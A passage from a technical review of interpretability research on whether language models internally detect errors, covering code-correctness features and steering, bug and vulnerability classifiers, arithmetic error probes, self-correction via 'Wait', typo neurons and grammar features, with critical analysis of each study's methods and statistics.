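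A rising failure rate is therefore enough to explain the improvement, and with a fixed threshold it is necessary. If the feature flags 381 problems and 272 answers fail, the F1 can't exceed 0.833, even if every failure is among the flagged problems. An F1 of 0.986 would require at least 95% of the answers to fail. The always-flag detector gets the same score when 97% fail. The paper's text gives no failure rate for temperature 1.4, but a rate that high is plausible for a small model that already failed 70% of the problems at temperature 0. The success feature's F1 fell as temperature rose, as expected if correct answers became rare.

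### Steering towards correct code

Tahimic and Cheng also steered with the features that had the best separation scores, adding α times each feature's direction to the residual stream. For the "correct" direction, they chose α = 29, which repaired the most programs.

Steering fixed 11 of the 272 failing programs (4.04%) and broke 17 of the 116 working ones (14.66%), lowering the number of working programs from 116 to 110. In one repaired program, a function for counting the letters in a string had returned zero for every letter before steering. In the instruction-tuned model, steering with the same direction and strength fixed 2.93% of failures.

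Tahimic and Cheng propose to avoid the damage by steering only when the failure feature predicts a failure. This would hardly help, because the feature wrongly flags 113 of the 116 working programs, so selective steering would leave at most three of them alone.

The 4.04% repair rate is weak evidence that the direction represents correctness, although the researchers report it as statistically significant. Almost any disturbance to the model will turn a few wrong programs into right ones. In one of the researchers' own controls, from a separate experiment, removing an unrelated feature corrected 5.5% of the failures. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because the 4.04% came from adding a direction rather than removing one.

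Steering with the "incorrect" direction failed. The search for a good strength gave α = 287, about ten times the other value, and the model's output filled with repeated 8s. The tokens this direction promotes most are mainly versions of the word "eight". The control feature also ruined the output at the same strength. Tahimic and Cheng accept that their separation score did not find a useful direction for incorrect code.

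Their last causal test removes a direction *d* from the model permanently. They changed every weight matrix *W* that writes to the residual stream:

W′ = W − W dᵀ d

Here *d* is a row vector of length 1, and the subtracted term is the part of the matrix's output that lies along it. After the subtraction, the model can no longer write in that direction. Removing the "correct" direction broke 83.6% of the programs that had worked, compared with 19.0% for the control feature. Removing the "incorrect" direction fixed 2.2% of the failures, less than the control's 5.5%.

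The large 83.6% effect shows that the model depends on the "correct" direction to produce working programs, but not that the direction represents correctness. After the removal, the model wrote task-relevant comments or nothing at all where it had previously written a function. The direction promotes spaces, tabs and comment marks. These results would fit a feature that means something like "start writing the program now". Such a feature would also be more common before successes than before failures, since a model that never starts the program always fails. To separate the two explanations, one could check whether the complete functions that the model still writes after the removal contain more bugs.

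Steering also changed the model's attention, the mechanism each layer uses to bring in information from earlier tokens. The "correct" direction raised the share of attention on the test cases by 14.6 percentage points, and the "incorrect" one lowered it by 12.7 points. Tahimic and Cheng infer that prompts should put examples before long descriptions, but they did not test this by changing the prompts.

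### Bugs in Java functions

A dictionary can also be used on existing code. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?*, Melo, Mamede and colleagues (2025) gave two models Java functions with known bugs and their repaired versions. The models were Gemma 2B and GPT-2 Small, a very small model that OpenAI released in 2019. One function builds a database address and adds a slash at the end even when no database name follows. The repaired version adds the slash only when there is a name.

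The team took 488 real bugs from a collection called Defects4J, 90 recent ones from GitBug-Java, and 162 that people had inserted on purpose into solutions from HumanEval, a programming benchmark. They used 80% of each dataset for training and 20% for testing. For each feature *j*, they measured how much its activation differed between the two versions of a function, averaged over the training pairs:

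Δⱼ = average of |fⱼ(buggy) − fⱼ(patched)|

They kept the features with the largest differences and used them to train a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees.

The vertical bars discard the sign of the difference. A feature that rises by 2 in half of the repairs and falls by 2 in the other half gets the same score as one that is always higher by 2 on the buggy version. The method therefore selects features that are sensitive to edits, and the random forest is used to determine which of them are informative about bugs. The study does not identify any single feature that functions like 1M/1013764.

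The best F1 was 0.89 on GitBug-Java, 0.76 on Defects4J and 0.67 on HumanEval. Melo and colleagues compared their classifiers, which were based on sparse features, with simpler ones based on word frequencies and with GraphCodeBERT and two sizes of ModernBERT, which they had fine-tuned for this task. The sparse-feature classifiers generally did better.

Every buggy function has a repaired partner, so half of the functions are faulty, and always answering "buggy" gives an F1 of 0.667. The HumanEval result is no better than that. The 0.89 is well above it, but the test set is a fifth of 90 pairs, or about 36 functions, so a single different answer would change the accuracy by almost three percentage points. The team also tried many layers and numbers of features, and describes no validation set separate from the training and test sets. If they picked the best combination by its test score, the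 0.89 is too high. The 0.76 on Defects4J, with about 195 test functions, is therefore the most convincing of the three results.

That score is surprising because it came from GPT-2 Small, which has little ability to write working Java. Its features may pick up surface differences between buggy and repaired code. For example, repairs often add a condition, so a classifier could learn to label functions with fewer conditions as buggy without any representation of the bug.

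Melo and colleagues raise a similar worry. They cite Heap and colleagues, who trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights and obtained features that scored about as well for interpretability as those from trained models. A classifier built on such features may be relying on patterns in the input rather than on anything the model learned to compute. A useful control would be a dictionary of random vectors, which *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses as a baseline on Gemma 2 2B. If a random forest did as well on random features, the 0.76 would be weak evidence about how the model represents bugs.

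### Dictionaries and security flaws in 2026

Shan, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, suggest why an ordinary dictionary might miss many bugs. They studied vulnerabilities, flaws an attacker could exploit, in four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The average activation for vulnerable code differed from the average for safe code, but in the deeper layers this difference was less than 5% as long as the overall average activation. An autoencoder trained only to rebuild activations can ignore such a small difference with little increase in error.

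To solve this, they trained the autoencoder with labels, adding a third term to its loss that penalises it when a classifier reading its features mistakes vulnerable code for safe code or the reverse. On BigVul, a collection of flaws in C and C++ programs, adding this term raised precision from 75% to 82% and recall from 55% to 78%. Although this improves detection, the features become weaker evidence about the model, because the training pushes them to represent vulnerabilities whether or not the model represents vulnerabilities as a distinct concept.

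Performance also fell sharply on other data. Shan and colleagues mainly report the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing. Their best scores were 0.79 on BigVul, 0.24 on the similar dataset PrimeVul, and 0.12 on PreciseBugs, where every test program is newer than the training programs. They argue that the method learns universal features of defects, since it works across the 13 programming languages in PreciseBugs. But all 13 languages also appear in the training data, and some test sets are tiny (six programs for Kotlin). They also trained a separate dictionary for each dataset and model, so no feature had to work on more than one dataset.

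In *CodeCircuit*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested transfer between programming languages. They had the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B solve the MBPP problems in Python, Java and C++, and used transcoders to build an attribution graph for each line of code. A classifier then used summary statistics of the graph, such as the number of active features and how densely they were connected, to predict whether the line was wrong. The labels came from GPT-4o, a larger model, rather than from running the programs.

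| Tested on | Trained on Python | Trained on Java | Trained on C++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Java | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| C++ | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.72 |

The numbers are AUROCs. He and colleagues describe the errors as having universal structural signs, because each transferred classifier beats a baseline based on the model's confidence in its tokens. However, that baseline scored only 0.51 to 0.56, and most of the signal is lost when a classifier is transferred between languages, even though the problems are the same. This loss counts against a shared error signal, but not decisively, because the classifier uses only the number of active features and how they connect, not which features they are. It could therefore miss a feature that fires on errors in all three languages.

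In one intervention, He and colleagues examined a binary search in which the model wrote `high = mid` instead of `high = mid - 1`, a mistake that can make the program loop forever. They used the graph to find a feature that they interpret as a crude matching strategy. When they set it to zero, the model wrote the correct line. This feature seems to have caused the error rather than detected it, and a single example doesn't show how often such repairs succeed.

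None of these dictionary studies tests its features outside code. Because the models and most of the dictionaries are public, it would be fairly easy to test Tahimic and Cheng's failure feature on arithmetic problems, or Melo and colleagues' selected features on essays with and without false claims.

In *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026) studied how several open models represent security flaws in code. Instead of using a dictionary, they took the difference between average activations on secure and insecure code. They found that the activations often indicate that code is insecure while the model is writing it, but the model writes it anyway. They also found distinguishable directions for different kinds of flaw, such as memory errors and failure to check a user's input.

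Insecure code often works, so researchers can test whether a model uses the same components to handle insecure code and broken code. In *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, Yan and Yao (2026) studied attention heads, the units within each layer that move information between tokens, in Llama 3.1 8B. They switched off one head at a time and measured how much this weakened the model's preference for safe programs over vulnerable ones, and for correct programs over incorrect ones. The heads that mattered most for safety were largely different from those that mattered most for correctness. For improper checking of security certificates, the two sets of 32 heads had only 2 in common. For unsafe loading of stored data, they shared 25 of 64.

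Steering towards safety alone tended to make the programs less correct. Adding a separate correctness direction at its own heads largely solved this. For unsafe data loading, the share of vulnerable programs fell from 64.7% to zero, and GPT-4.1 judged 94.1% of the programs correct. Yan and Yao also found that the heads where a probe best predicted whether code was safe were not the ones that influenced the outcome. The correlation between the heads' rankings by probe accuracy and by influence was never above 0.072.

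## Detecting mistakes in arithmetic and multi-step reasoning

Error signals are simpler to look for in arithmetic than in code, because a sum has one right answer that can be found without running a program. To notice the mistake in "5 + 8 = 16. So Jane has 16 apples" by doing the arithmetic, a model has to work out that 5 + 8 is 13, compare this with the 16 in the text, and pass the result of the comparison to the layers that choose its next word. A model could instead check only whether the two totals in the text match. This check would catch "5 + 8 = 16. So Jane has 13 apples" but miss the mistake in the first example, where both totals are 16.

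### Decoding the model's answer and the true one

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, asked whether a model's activations contain the true sum even when the model answers incorrectly. They had the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B add three-digit numbers, and used probes to read the residual stream at the equals sign, just before the answer. The model got 3,329 of 319,972 sums wrong, about 1%. All but one of these errors had the wrong hundreds digit, so the probes only had to predict that digit.

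The team trained some probes to predict the digit the model was about to write, and others to predict the correct digit. A probe that places the digits along a straight line failed. In the deeper layers, the digits lie roughly on a circle, like the hours on a clock face, so the team also built a circular probe. It measures the activation *x* along two learned vectors and turns the result into an angle:

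θ = atan2(w₁ · x, w₂ · x)

digit = 10θ / 2π

In the last few layers, this probe predicted the model's own digit with about 92% accuracy and the correct digit with over 90%, on a dataset that included many wrong answers. Two more flexible kinds of probe did about as well.

A flexible probe might get the correct digit by learning to add the two input numbers, which the activations also contain. Sun and colleagues found that probes could read the digits of both inputs at layer 5 with 88% to 100% accuracy, but could read the true sum well only in much later layers. A probe that did the addition itself should have succeeded at layer 5. The team cautiously concludes that the probes refine partial and noisy information about the sum that the model fails to use fully.

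To detect errors, the team decoded both digits and predicted a mistake whenever they differed. They also trained some detectors directly on whether the model was right. Most detectors exceeded 90% accuracy in the later layers. On addition problems from GSM8K, a collection of school maths questions, the detectors reached 80% to 90% when the model wrote each step as an equation. Detectors trained only on bare sums still reached about 85% on these problems. When the model wrote its steps more freely, the best detector reached 72%.

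These accuracies come from datasets in which about half the answers are wrong, but errors are rarer in real use. Suppose 100 of 10,000 sums are wrong, and a detector is right 95% of the time on both correct and incorrect sums. It would flag 95 of the incorrect sums but also 495 correct ones, so about five out of six flags would be false.

Flagging errors also did little to help the model correct them. In a set of 685 GSM8K steps, the detector flagged 178 real errors and 22 correct steps. The team then prompted the model to redo each flagged step. The best prompts fixed 11.8% of the errors and left all 22 correct steps unchanged.

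In the detectors that decode two digits, the researchers compare the digits outside the model, so these detectors don't show that the model has an internal "wrong" signal. The activations could contain both a 6 and a 7 without any part of the model checking whether they match. When digits lie on circles, no single direction corresponds to "these two digits differ". The pair 3 and 4 puts the activation in a different place from the pair 7 and 8, and representing what the two pairs have in common takes a further, nonlinear step. None of the five detectors was a single linear direction, so the study doesn't show whether the model has one for wrong sums. Comparing digits also can't detect a misspelt variable or a false claim about history.

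### Why models accept sums they could correct

Sun and colleagues studied a signal of the model's own errors before it had written its answer. Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *The Validation Gap*, studied errors already in the text. They gave four small models one-line addition problems with worked solutions, and had each model complete a statement about whether the solution was valid. Each faulty solution was paired with a correct version, and a model scored a point only if it judged both correctly.

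| Model | Wrong number in the sum only | Same wrong number in the sum and the final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.5% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 99.0% | 3.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 87.7% | 12.3% |
| Phi-3 Mini (3.8B) | 89.5% | 41.0% |

All four models got every one of these sums right when they had to complete the equation themselves. They could compute that 5 + 8 is 13, but usually accepted a solution that gave the sum as 16 twice.

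To find out why, the team looked for the circuit, the small set of connections inside a model that produces the verdicts. The basic technique is activation patching, in which researchers run the model on a faulty solution and on a correct version of it, copy one component's activation from one run into the other, and see whether the verdict changes. Testing every connection this way would take too long, so the team used a faster approximation. Fewer than 0.1% of the connections were enough to reproduce the models' verdicts.

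These circuits include attention heads that carry out the shortcut, which the researchers call consistency heads. Each one links a digit in the final answer to the corresponding digit in the sum, and its attention is strong when the two digits are the same. When the team copied the attention patterns of a few such heads from a solution that contradicts itself into one that repeats the same wrong number, the models detected many more of the repeated errors. The team also multiplied the patterns by more than three, so the experiment shows that the heads can control the verdict, but it doesn't show how much they contribute at normal strength.

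The models seem to rely on the shortcut because they compute the true sum too late to use it in the check. Most of the checking happens in the middle layers, but probes could generally read the sum only in the upper layers, and a middle layer can't use a number that only a later layer produces. Phi-3 Mini was the only model in which probes could read the sum fairly well in the middle layers, and it was also the best at catching repeated errors. This fits the explanation, but four models are too few to establish a link.

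The team then made the true sum available earlier in Qwen2.5 1.5B. They took the residual stream from layer 22, where probes can read the sum, and added it to layer 1 at the next digit. They report an improvement of around 81% on repeated errors, presumably percentage points, since the model started at 12%. The added vector can't simply have made the model call everything invalid, because it would then have failed on the correct counterparts.

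This is good evidence for a check on arithmetic, but not for a general representation of error. The circuits for a wrong sum and a wrong final answer overlap heavily, but both errors create a mismatch between two written numbers. The heads would not detect a mistake that the text repeats consistently. The experiments cover only sums of two single-digit numbers in models that are tiny by current standards. Larger models may well check the arithmetic itself.

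The order of the layers also suggests one way written reasoning could help. Once a model writes "5 + 8 = 13", the true sum is in the text and available to the lowest layers. Even a simple consistency check could then detect that 13 conflicts with the 16.

### What produces the word "Wait"

In *Finding Sparse Autoencoder Representations of Errors in CoT Prompting*, Theodorus, Swaytha and colleagues (2025) set out to study logical inconsistencies, invented facts and arithmetic mistakes in a model's intermediate steps. Studying all three with a single dictionary could usefully test the one-concept hypothesis by showing whether the same features respond to each. But the abstract of this short workshop paper describes the work as an initial step and gives no model, sample size or result, so it is not evidence for or against the hypothesis.

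Other dictionary studies have looked at how models correct themselves. Reasoning models, which developers train to write out long solutions before answering, often interrupt themselves with "Wait" and go back over a step. This may be a sign that the model has detected a mistake.

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, traced the source of this word in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The Chinese company DeepSeek made this model by training an existing one, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on solutions written by its much larger reasoning model R1. Besides attention, each layer of a transformer contains an MLP, a small network that processes each token's vector separately. The team trained a transcoder *T* to reproduce only what the new training had changed in each MLP:

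MLP_reasoning(x) ≈ MLP_base(x) + T(x)

The transcoder's features therefore represent computation that the reasoning training added. The transcoder has about 229,000 features across 28 layers. A language model classified a sample of 7,000 and labelled only 8.6% as related to reasoning behaviour.

In the team's main example, the model solves a competition problem and correctly concludes that the answer is 70, but the most likely next token is "Wait". In the attribution graph, the largest contributors are features that promote backtracking words. Some of their input comes from features that fire on prompt formatting that is the same for every question, and the rest comes directly from the tokens of the text.

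Hu and colleagues emphasise that the answer "70" made no meaningful contribution in the graph and that no transcoder feature seemed to verify anything or express uncertainty. Graphs for other uses of "Wait", including some from the middle of a solution, looked similar.

The team confirmed the role of these features by removing 4,812 that promote hesitation words and 811 that fire on the prompt's formatting, together 2.4% of the total. Without them, the rate of "wait" fell from 5.5 to 0.5 per 1,000 tokens, and the average response shrank from 7,800 tokens to 3,500. Accuracy did not change on three of four benchmarks, but it fell from 26% to 20% on the fourth, a set of hard competition problems called AIME 2025. Accuracy should have fallen more if most uses of "wait" led the model to fix a mistake.

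The graph is weak evidence that the model doesn't detect errors. In the main example the answer was right, so there was no error to detect. The method also assigns features only to the changes in the MLPs. If Qwen2.5-Math could already detect mistakes, and the new training merely connected this ability to the word "Wait", no verification feature would appear. Checks done by attention, such as those of the consistency heads, wouldn't appear as features either. The missing contribution from "70" is stronger evidence, because the team traced influence through the original MLPs too.

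### Do "reasoning features" track reasoning?

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, used a sparse autoencoder to look for reasoning behaviours without labels. They trained a small dictionary of 2,048 features on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, using its solutions to 500 maths problems. They split each solution into steps and took one activation per step instead of using every token. After training, they had GPT-5 label the steps as reflection (re-examining earlier work), backtracking (switching to a new approach) or neither.

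The team averaged the directions of the features specific to reflection into one vector *w*, and used it to steer the model at the end of each step:

h′ = h + α w (w · h)

Here *h* is the activation. A positive α strengthens any reflection component already in *h*, and a negative α weakens it. On AIME 2025, the number of reflection steps was 90.5 without steering, 58.6 with α = −1.5, and 166.9 with α = 1.5. The vector came from maths problems but had similar effects on science questions and logic puzzles.

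Another vector, which the team chose because it makes the model's predictions more certain, reduced reflection steps from 90.5 to 33.8 and backtracking steps from 35.5 to 5.9. Accuracy fell from 23.3% to 20.0%, a difference of one problem out of 30.

These vectors control how much the model rechecks its work, but the study doesn't test whether they respond to errors. In the paper's example, the model converts a point to polar coordinates and gets the same correct answer with two, four or six reflection steps, depending on the steering. The team also steered at the final layer, where little computation remains before the model chooses a word. The reflection vector could therefore work mainly by making words such as "Wait" more likely.

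Ma and colleagues point out that a feature could respond only to the word "wait", and that turning it up could still produce more of that word and change the style of the solution. Their tests with inserted words started with the 100 features that best separated reasoning from ordinary web text in each of 22 configurations of model, layer and dataset. They counted some features as responding even though the effects were small. In one layer of Gemma 3 12B, for example, 23 of the 100 responded strongly, 22 responded less and 55 hardly at all.

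The team then examined 248 of the features that had resisted this test. For each one, Gemini 3 Pro proposed what the feature detects, then wrote non-reasoning text that should activate it and paraphrases of real reasoning that should not. Within the limit of ten attempts, it found counterexamples of both kinds for every feature, so the team classified none of them as genuine reasoning features. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

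Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect this. Suppose that reasoning text always contains a cue such as "wait", which has its own direction, while the reasoning itself varies over *n* other directions with total strength *b*. The component along each of those *n* directions is then typically about b/√n. The sparsity penalty λ sets any component smaller than λ/2 to zero. With b = 1, λ = 0.4 and n = 4, the typical component is 0.5, which is above the cutoff of 0.2. With n = 100 it is 0.1, and by the team's formula the dictionary recovers at most about 5% of the reasoning signal's energy (its squared length). The dictionary still keeps the cue, because all of the cue's strength lies in one direction. An error signal that varies from one mistake to the next could be lost in the same way as the reasoning signal.

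However, Ma and colleagues set a strict standard for a genuine feature. A feature can be useful without surviving ten rounds of deliberate attempts to fool it, and they accept that many features together may carry information about reasoning. They also chose their candidates by comparing reasoning with web text, rather than sound reasoning with faulty reasoning. Their result is a good reason to doubt labels such as "reflection", but it provides little evidence about whether models detect errors.

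Their small steering experiment is also inconclusive. Turning up one feature in Gemma 3 12B lowered accuracy on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, from 37.9% to 13.6%. Guessing among the four options would give 25%, so the steering probably damaged the model's output in some general way.

### Noticing an error or rechecking by habit

If "Wait" is only a habit, it should be as common after correct steps as after mistakes. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, built a test around this idea. They give a model a partly finished solution with correct steps, or a copy with one arithmetic error, and record whether it writes a word such as "wait", "hmm" or "actually" within two sentences. Let H be the share of faulty copies that get such a word, and F the share of correct ones. The team then calculates:

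d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0. The sensitivity d′ is zero if errors make no difference to how often the model uses these words. The second number, c, falls as the model uses them more readily, whether or not there is an error.

Kou and colleagues applied the test to OLMo-3, an open model whose developers have released checkpoints from every stage of training. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct final answers, made the model's use of "Wait" both more sensitive to errors and more liberal. For example, if the hit rate (H) rose from 40% to 80% and the false-alarm rate (F) rose from 10% to 30%, sensitivity (d′) would increase from 1.03 to 1.37 and the criterion (c) would fall from 0.77 to −0.16. The model would distinguish errors better but raise false alarms three times as often.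 So OLMo-3 writes "Wait" partly in response to errors and partly from a general tendency to write it.

Models seem to get the habit of writing "wait" mostly from their training text. OLMo-3 wrote it about 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens after its initial training, and 4.03 times after a later stage that included written reasoning. Models can also become much better at maths without the habit. In 18 cases where developers applied reinforcement learning to models that didn't use the word, accuracy on maths problems rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but "wait" stayed rare in 17 of them.

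Rechecking out of habit can still lead to real corrections, because it may reveal a mistake that the model had not detected. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) appended "Wait" to the output of models that were not running in a reasoning mode. DeepSeek-V3's score rose from 0.567 to 0.902, almost equal to the 0.908 of the reasoning model R1. Qwen3-14B, with its reasoning mode turned off, went from 0.117 to 0.868. The models did not need to detect an error before rechecking, since the test supplied the word.

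The best evidence that detection can come first is *Finding an error detection feature in DeepSeek R1*, a post on the forum LessWrong about a weekend project. It uses the same 7-billion-parameter model as Hu and colleagues. The author cut the model's maths solutions off about halfway and made a copy of each with the last number changed. Subtracting the average activation for the originals from the average for the altered copies gave a single direction at layer 20. Raising the activation along this direction made the model correct itself when nothing was wrong, and lowering it made the model ignore mistakes, including the claim that Tokyo is the capital of France.

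The direction becomes active on the wrong number, before the model can write "Wait". Most of its effect passes through later layers, so it doesn't simply promote that word. In the model's own unaltered solutions, the highest activation found was on a clear error that the model never corrected. This suggests the direction tracks the error and not just the coming correction. This finding is compatible with the attribution graph, since the original Qwen model may already have had the direction before its reasoning training.

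However, the author kept only the 44% of pairs in which the altered number made words like "Wait" much more likely. This selection favours a direction linked to those words. The author also reports no rates of missed errors or false alarms.

A more general problem is that a number changed by an experimenter is unexpected as well as wrong, so a model might react to an improbable token without representing it as false. The uncorrected error in the model's own solution is some evidence against this, but it is only one example. A better control would insert steps that are equally surprising but true.

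Models can also recover from errors without mentioning them. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted mistakes such as "3 + 4 = 6" into the reasoning of four models. In three models distilled from R1, the written reasoning usually carried the mistake through to a wrong conclusion, but the final answer was still correct in 55% to 78% of GSM8K problems. These models openly corrected the mistake in fewer than 6% of problems. The fourth model, Qwen3-4B, corrected it openly in 42.7% and silently in 20.1%.

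Phan and colleagues interpret the silent recoveries as a hidden ability to detect errors, but a model could also get the right answer by repeating the calculation without detecting the earlier mistake. The team tried to rule this out by hiding the question, and the recoveries persisted. However, the numbers 3 and 4 were still in the reasoning, so the model could have added them again.

The team also computed a "critique vector" by subtracting the average activation in normal runs from the average in silent recoveries. They report that adding this vector made the models better at identifying mistakes, and subtracting it made them worse. In the largest model, the word the vector promotes most is "Wait". The vector therefore seems to affect both error detection and the language of correction, which makes the two hard to separate.

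Silent recovery is much rarer when the mistake is the model's own. When the R1 models' unaltered reasoning reached a wrong conclusion on a GSM8K problem, the final answer was right only about 7% to 11% of the time. One likely reason is that these problems are harder for the models, which may be unable to compute the right answer. Results from inserted errors may therefore overstate how well models catch their own mistakes.

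Some experimental models revise their answers without writing out any reasoning. *Latent reasoning models* repeat their internal computation several times before answering, and researchers can read the model's preferred answer at each step. In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026), one such model settled on an answer and later switched in 32% of cases. In 72% of the switches, it abandoned the wrong option most similar in meaning to the question, compared with 25% expected by chance. This looks more like correction than random switching, but only 52% of the switches ended at the right answer.

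*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* proposes a link between these findings. Its experiments show that an internal confidence signal predicts which errors a model can correct, and it suggests that reasoning models have learned to use this signal to trigger backtracking. One could test this hypothesis directly by finding mistakes that a reasoning model makes and corrects by itself, then holding the suspected error direction at its normal level for correct text. If corrections became rarer while "Wait" stayed as common after correct steps, error detection would be driving the corrections. So far, it is fairly clear that errors make self-correction more likely in some models, but it is not clear that the models represent them as errors, and much of the rechecking happens when nothing is wrong.

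## Typos, flaws and false claims in prose

A sentence can contain a misspelling, a grammatical error or a false claim, and a model might detect one of these flaws without detecting the others. The table shows how several kinds of perfect detector would respond to four short sentences.

| Sentence | Mention feature | Typo detector | Grammar detector | Falsehood detector | General error feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
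| "He admitted his mistake" | Fires | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| "Turn rihgt at the corner" | Silent | Fires | Silent | Silent | Fires |
| "The keys is on the table" | Silent | Silent | Fires | Silent | Fires |
| "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" | Silent | Silent | Silent | Fires | Fires |

Real detectors would not separate these errors so neatly. A grammar detector might also fire on "rihgt", which is not an English word. A proper test also needs a correct version of each flawed sentence ("Turn right", "The keys are", "in Paris"), because a feature that fires on both versions is responding to the topic. A feature that detects the false claim about the Eiffel Tower should not fire before the word "Rome", because the sentence is not false until then.

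### Features that respond to talk about flaws

OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (June 2024) presents a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4, which is now an old model. It describes one of them as a feature for "phrases relating to things (especially humans) being flawed". In one passage that activates the feature, a parent assures a toddler that everyone has terrible days. In another, a programmer says that every language and framework they have used "had warts and issues". Two others are religious texts about not putting hope in other people and about churches on an imperfect Earth. The last passage describes a flawless mental image: "What perfection! Not the slightest blurring."

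These passages share the topic of imperfection, not a flaw in the writing. The feature is therefore a mention feature, though an unusually abstract one, since it covers both software and sin and doesn't depend on words like "mistake". The last passage suggests that the topic may be perfection, whether present or absent. The feature might not fire on "He admitted his mistake", which is about a single act rather than human nature.

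The label could also be too broad. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind the dictionary, warns that this is a common problem. It cites a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which an explanation covering every use of "stop" still gets a high score. "Flawed" might also be too broad for a feature that responds mainly to remarks that nobody is perfect.

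Neuronpedia, which hosts public feature dictionaries, lists a GPT-2 Small feature labeled "mentions of errors or mistakes". Its direction most strongly promotes the word "mistake", followed by "mistakes", "error", "misunderstanding" and "typo".

This feature can't be detecting whether anything is wrong, because it reads the residual stream before the first layer. Each vector there is the sum of one vector for the token and one for its position, with no information from other tokens. In "The keys is on the table" and "The key is on the table", the word "is" comes third, so its vector is identical in both sentences and the feature must have the same value. At most, a feature at this depth could respond to a fixed list of tokens that are usually misspellings. We would also expect a feature that stands for the word "mistake" to promote these words, since GPT-2 uses the same word vectors for its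 input and its output.

Another GPT-2 feature, one layer later, has a label about "mistakes, errors, flaws, and vulnerabilities", but Neuronpedia lists mostly word endings as its outputs, such as "lessly", "ously" and "lessness". The feature probably fires on the token "flaw" and helps the model complete words like "flawlessly", which describe the absence of flaws.

A feature from layer 9 of Gemma 2 2B promotes "mistakes", "errors", the French "erreurs" and the Spanish "errores". This list shows that the feature covers many words for flaws, but it doesn't show that the feature covers many kinds of flaw, as a general error feature would. According to Neuronpedia, it is active on about one token in 200, compared with one in 5,000 for the first GPT-2 feature, so it presumably responds to more than the words themselves. It may respond to the surrounding discussion, as its label suggests, or to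 some actual errors. Running it on "The keys is on the table" would help settle this.

Other candidates have similar problems:

- A GPT-2 feature from layer 8 has a label about spelling and pronunciation errors, but the words Neuronpedia lists include "pronunciation", "alphabet" and "verbs". This suggests talk about language.
- A GPT-2 feature from layer 6, with the label "errors or issues in text", promotes "Invalid", "missing" and "Please", which are typical of software notices. Neuronpedia reports that it is active on nearly 2% of tokens, which is probably too often for a detector of real mistakes in web text.
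- For a feature from Gemma 2 9B, Neuronpedia gives two labels from different language models. One is about spelling and grammar, and the other is about the word "sic" in brackets, which editors put after an error in a quotation. A feature that fires on "sic" would often be active near real errors, but it would be responding to the editor's mark.

### Misspellings

Models often interpret misspelt words correctly, so some part of them must deal with the misspelling. Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, looked for the neurons responsible in ten open models. They gave each model a definition, such as "a young swan", and asked for the word ("cygnet"). They kept only the definitions for which the model gave the right word, then inserted a random letter or digit into an important word, as in "a youneg swan".

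A typo also changes how the text splits into tokens. "Young" is one token, but "youneg" becomes "you" and "neg", and a neuron might respond to the split and not to the misspelling. The team therefore made a third version with the correct spelling but an unusual split ("y" and "oung"). They gave each neuron the score

Δ = a_typo − max(a_clean, a_split)

where each *a* is the neuron's average activation on one version. The 0.5% of neurons with the highest scores are the "typo neurons". To find out what these do, the team set them to zero in three Gemma 2 models, and compared the result with setting an equal number of random neurons to zero.

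| Model | Correct spelling, random neurons off | Correct spelling, typo neurons off | Misspelling, random neurons off | Misspelling, typo neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 98% | 84% | 87% | 73% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 99% | 93% | 96% | 90% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 98% | 96% | 94% | 91% |

In the smallest model, switching off the typo neurons reduced the share of words the model identified from misspelt definitions by 14 percentage points more than switching off random neurons did. The extra drop was just as large for definitions without typos. The larger models show the same pattern with smaller drops. A neuron that only flagged typos should hardly matter when there is no typo. Tsuji and colleagues conclude that these neurons also help with grammar and word structure in general. A few dedicated typo detectors could still be hidden among them, since the team switched off the whole group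 at once.

Typo neurons can also be active when the model fails to repair a typo. In Gemma 2 2B, more of them were active in the middle layers when a typo caused a wrong answer, and more were active in somewhat earlier layers when the typo did no harm.

A model can also recover a word without detecting an error. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) studied models that receive error-free text as single characters instead of the usual tokens, and found that the intended words reappear in their activations. A model might turn "rihgt" into "right" in much the same way, leaving little trace of the typo for later layers to detect. That could help explain why the code error feature 1M/1013764 did not activate on the misspelt walking directions, although it did activate on the same misspelling in code.

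### Ungrammatical sentences

One dictionary feature seems to respond to grammatical errors themselves. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested dictionary features on 113 classification tasks, one of which used CoLA, a collection of English sentences labeled for grammatical acceptability. In a dictionary of about 1 million features for Gemma 2 9B, feature 369585 separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences with an AUROC of 0.76, and it appeared to fire on the ungrammatical ones.

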